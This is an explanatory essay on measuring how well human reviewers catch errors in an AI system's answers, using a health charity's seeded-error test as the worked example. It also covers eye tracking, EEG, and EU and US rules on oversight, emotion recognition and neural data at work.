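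*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, noticing an error achieves little if nobody stops the output. The paper applies its framework to hiring and identifies a risk that two people formally responsible for oversight would each leave the job to the other. A test should therefore follow each error until someone corrects it or it gets through.

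### Preparing the test

Suppose a health charity uses an AI system to answer patients' questions from its leaflets, and a reviewer spends about two minutes checking each answer before it goes out. To test the reviewer, the charity first has to decide which errors matter, such as a wrong dose but not a clumsy sentence. Its definition of an error should be precise enough for two people to agree whether, for example, rounding 4.8 to 5 counts. Answers that mislead by leaving something out need a separate test.

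The charity then needs real errors. To find them, two specialists could each check the same 1,000 answers against the leaflets, without hurrying. This would also show how common each type of error is. If one specialist finds 16 errors and the other finds 15, and 12 of them are errors both found, together they have found 19 different errors. A standard estimate of the total, including errors both missed, is 16 × 15 / 12 = 20. This assumes that the errors one specialist finds are no easier than average for the other to find. In practice, some errors are hard for everyone to find, so the true total is probably higher.

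Patients' complaints could supply more errors, but only ones that somebody has noticed. Errors invented for the test may be too easy to spot, like "set the moon" in Rao and colleagues' experiment. Collecting the AI system's own errors from more answers is better, even though it takes longer.

For each error, the specialists should write a corrected version of the same answer. Half of the reviewers see the answer with the error and half see the corrected version. If reviewers reject the answer with the error more often, its topic, length or style can't be the reason.

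Reviewers should know that the test contains seeded errors, but not which answers contain them or how many there are. Someone outside the review team can keep a list of the seeded answers and make sure none of them reaches a patient. The work should otherwise be as close to normal as possible, with the usual deadlines and access to the leaflets.

The software should record each decision and how long it took, which leaflets the reviewer opened, and how sure the reviewer was. It should also record which words the reviewer objected to. Otherwise, a reviewer who queries a correct phone number but misses the wrong dose beside it would get credit for finding the error. The software should record the reviewer's correction too, because the correction may be wrong.

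### A worked example

One reviewer checks 600 answers, 60 of which contain a seeded error. The reviewer rejects 48 of the 60 and 27 of the 540 sound answers. The hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, which gives a d′ of 2.49 and a c of 0.40.

With only 60 errors, the hit rate is fairly uncertain. One standard method, the Wilson interval, gives these limits for a proportion p based on n cases:

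[p + k²/2n ± k√(p(1 − p)/n + k²/4n²)] / (1 + k²/n)

For a 95% interval, k is 1.96. If p is 0.8 and n is 60, the limits are about 68% and 88%. The table shows what this means for 1,000 answers at three error rates, assuming the reviewer performs as well as in the test.

| Errors in 1,000 answers | Missed at a hit rate of 80% | Missed at 88% to 68% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.6 to 1.6 |
| 20 | 4 | 2.4 to 6.4 |
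| 50 | 10 | 6 to 16 |

The error rate is uncertain too. If it is based on 20 errors found in a sample of 1,000 answers, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 13 to 31 per 1,000. Given both uncertainties, the reviewer would miss about 2 to 8 errors per 1,000 answers.

The reviewer would also reject about 49 of the 980 sound answers. If one in ten of these rejections led to a wrong correction, the reviewer would add about five new errors while missing four old ones. The charity would still be better off, with about nine errors instead of 20, but the hit rate alone would overstate the review's benefit.

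The hit rate may also differ between types of error. Suppose the test contained 20 errors of each of these types.

| Type of error | Caught | Hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or date | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| Claim that isn't in the leaflet | 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| Wrong name that fits the context | 13 of 20 | 65% | 43% to 82% |

The reviewer seems to be worst at spotting wrong names, but with 20 errors of each type, the difference could be due to chance. The overall hit rate depends on the mix of errors. If half of the system's real errors are wrong names and the other two types make up a quarter each, the expected hit rate is 76% instead of 80%. The charity should also consider the harm that missed errors could cause, since one wrong dose may matter more than several wrong names.

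A test that measures only accuracy can miss a change in how people decide. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 British adults judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some participants had help from a simulated AI system that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and d′, a measure of how well people distinguish sets with the theme from sets without it, did not differ significantly between the groups. But the three groups that saw the AI's recommendations had a criterion 0.19 to 0.34 lower than the group without AI, meaning that they needed less evidence before accepting a theme.

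Another group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation. Its criterion did not differ significantly from that of people without AI, but its members took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw a simple recommendation. Benk and Miller call the lower criterion a hidden bias. That may be too harsh, because the people without AI had a very cautious criterion of about 1.16, and a lower one could have been an improvement. Still, a charity comparing two review systems would want to know about such a change, and measuring accuracy would not have revealed it.

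### Why realistic tests take so long

The 60 errors in the example made up 10% of the answers. At a realistic error rate of 2%, the charity would need five times as many answers to include 60 errors.

| Share of answers with an error | Answers needed for 60 errors | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 | 4 hours |
| 10% | 600 | 20 hours |
| 2% | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 0.5% | 12,000 | 400 hours |

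Adding more seeded errors shortens the test but can make the result too optimistic, because people object less readily when errors are rare. Suppose the reviewer's criterion is 0.4 higher at an error rate of 2% than in the test, while d′ is the same. The hit rate then falls from 80% to 67%, and the reviewer misses between six and seven errors per 1,000 answers instead of four. A hit rate of 67% is just below the interval of 68% to 88%, which accounts for chance in the test but not for differences between the test and the job.

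Sharing the test among many reviewers makes a realistic error rate more practical. Twenty people could each check 150 answers, containing three errors on average, in about five hours. The charity would learn how well the group performs but almost nothing about any individual. The interval would also be somewhat wider than for 60 independent decisions, because decisions made by the same person tend to be similar.

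Comparing two review systems takes even more errors. If different reviewers used each system, the charity would need about 200 errors per system to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the hit rate from 80% to 90%. At a 2% error rate, that means about 10,000 answers per system. The charity could reasonably compare the systems on answers with a higher error rate, then run a smaller check of the better one at a realistic rate.

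### What eye tracking and EEG can add

A seeded-error test shows that the reviewer missed 12 errors, but not why. Gaube and colleagues list three conditions for successful monitoring. The relevant information has to be available, the person has to notice it, and the person has to interpret it correctly. An eye tracker can help to show which of these failed, especially if the researchers also ask directly about each fact afterwards, as in studies of the Moses illusion. They might find this pattern:

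| What happened | Misses | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's eyes never rested on the wrong words | 4 | Shorter answers, breaks, a clearer layout |
| The reviewer read the words but didn't know the fact or open the leaflet | 5 | The relevant passage beside each answer |
| The reviewer read the words and knew the right fact | 3 | A second reviewer, a prompt to compare specific details |

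It would be hard to tell from people's decisions alone where they looked, and they may not remember. Categories based on where people looked are only a guide, because someone can look at a wrong name without thinking about it.

Eye tracking is also useful for comparing interfaces in a laboratory. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* found in two online experiments that interface design can affect how well people detect errors in information extracted by an AI system. One experiment varied the information people received beforehand, and the other varied how the information appeared during the task. If a new layout raised the hit rate, an eye tracker could show whether people had spent more time on the source or had read everything more slowly.

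Physiological measures might also help locate lapses during a shift. If the reviewer in the example worked five four-hour shifts, the five first hours together would contain about 15 seeded errors, as would the five second hours, and so on. A drop from 13 of 15 caught in the first hour to 10 in the fourth could easily be chance. EEG or eye tracking supplies data every minute, so it could show a gradual decline much sooner. However, researchers would first have to show that people miss more errors when the measure indicates a lapse.

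None of these measures can show that an answer is correct or replace a hit rate. A reviewer who doesn't know the right dose may show no unusual brain response or eye movements when reading a false one, and decoders have performed close to chance on the errors people missed.

The best argument for physiological measures is that they can explain a disappointing hit rate and suggest what to change. It is much stronger for eye tracking than for EEG. Reviewers can work almost normally in front of an eye tracker, and the charity can act on the finding that they never look at the leaflet. EEG needs more equipment and calibration, and its results are harder to interpret. For most employers, a seeded-error test with a record of opened sources would be a better use of money. Researchers have more reason to use EEG because they are still trying to find out what happens when people miss an error.

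### What the EU requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" AI systems while they are in use. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. The people overseeing a system should understand its abilities and limits, be able to override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. These rules would not normally cover a magazine editor who checks a chatbot's summary.

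Knowing about automation bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. In Qazi and colleagues' study, faulty recommendations lowered even the trained doctors' scores. Article 14 sets no minimum hit rate, so an employer could cite a training course as evidence of compliance without knowing how many errors its reviewers miss.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist that covers, for example, whether the reviewer has been trained and whether the system has a stop button. Researchers could also run experiments to test whether people actually catch errors and intervene. Checklists cost less than experiments but may show little about whether oversight is effective, and experimental results may not apply to other workplaces. The paper suggests combining the two,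 such as by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result.

Combining a checklist with a seeded-error test, in which errors are inserted deliberately to see whether reviewers catch them, seems sensible because a clear checklist result can still be wrong about whether oversight works. High-risk systems should therefore have at least a small seeded-error test even when they pass the checklist. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch* (2025) supports this emphasis on results, defining effective oversight as human involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes".

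The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply generally from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July and gave employers more time to prepare. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

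The Omnibus does not change the wording of Article 14, but the European Union may limit some requirements, including those on oversight, for AI in certain products if other safety laws protect people equally well. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies. The Omnibus also rewrites the duty to support staff's knowledge of AI, and states that employers need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

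### Monitoring attention at work

The AI Act also bans using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban already applies, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. It covers both employers who use such systems and companies that sell them, and it applies at every stage from recruitment to dismissal, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*.

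Whether the ban covers attention monitoring depends on what the system infers. The European Commission's guidelines exclude physical states such as fatigue and pain, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #25* by the law firm Freshfields. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* describes one permitted example, a system that detects fatigue in pilots to prevent accidents. A program that records only whether a reviewer looked at a leaflet infers no emotion, so the ban probably doesn't cover it.

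A program that rates a reviewer's interest, boredom or frustration would be much riskier, and calling the result an "attention score" wouldn't make it legal. The Commission considers that the ban also covers attempts to infer intentions from biometric data. Freshfields lists typing patterns and body movements as examples of such data, and EEG and eye movements probably count too. An employer who used EEG to find out whether an editor privately doubted a quotation could therefore have a legal problem even if doubt isn't an emotion.

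Fatigue can be hard to separate from emotion. Langer and colleagues ask whether a system is allowed to detect fatigue that is a symptom of depression. The safety exception might cover someone who checks drug doses, but an employer who wants better magazine articles would struggle to rely on it. Courts may also interpret the ban differently from the Commission. Data protection law still applies to systems that fall outside the ban.

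### Neural data and consent

In November 2025, the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology. It is not legally binding, but it deals directly with monitoring at work. UNESCO's guide to the recommendation, *The Ethics of Neurotechnology*, explains that it covers brain recordings and other data that can reveal mental states, such as eye tracking and heart rate.

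Under the recommendation, employers should consult workers and decide with them before introducing neurotechnology. Each worker should be free to refuse or to stop at any time, and employers should use the data only for purposes the worker has agreed to. Smedley (2025) reports that the recommendation also warns against using neurotechnology to monitor productivity or profile employees. A study of how an interface affects error detection could meet these conditions, but compulsory monitoring of reviewers could not.

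The United States has no comprehensive federal law specifically on neural data. By February 2026, four states (Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut) had passed laws that cover it, according to Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026). Bass, Berry & Sims' *You Read My Mind* explains that California's law, unlike Colorado's, protects employees, which makes it especially relevant to reviewers. California's definition of neural data covers measurements of nervous system activity but excludes anything inferred from other data. The law would therefore cover EEG but probably not a record of where someone looked, although other privacy rules might cover that.

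Montana requires express consent for several uses of neural data, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026). Connecticut generally prohibits processing such data unless it is reasonably necessary or the person consents. Connecticut's definition covers only activity of the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord). Bills proposed in Illinois and Vermont in 2026 would let individuals sue.

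Consent is harder to give freely at work than in a university laboratory. A reviewer may agree to wear electrodes because refusing could look uncooperative. Researchers could recruit paid volunteers whom the employer doesn't manage. If employees take part, an outside research group could keep the recordings and give the employer only group results. Everyone should agree beforehand that nobody will use the data in appraisals, promotions or dismissals, and agree when the researchers will delete it.

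These limits also protect employees from measurement errors. Suppose a system recognises both attention and inattention correctly 90% of the time, and a reviewer is inattentive for 24 minutes of an eight-hour day. It would flag about 22 of those minutes, but also about 46 minutes when the reviewer is paying attention. A manager who treated every flag as a lapse would be wrong about two-thirds of the time. Reviewers who knew about the monitoring might also learn to rest their eyes on the source without reading it.

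An employer can also misuse the results of a seeded-error test. If one reviewer catches 48 of 60 errors and another catches 52, the second's hit rate is about seven percentage points higher. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −7 to +20 points, so the employer can't tell from the test which reviewer is better. If the employer penalised every miss, the first reviewer could overtake the second just by rejecting more answers, including correct ones.
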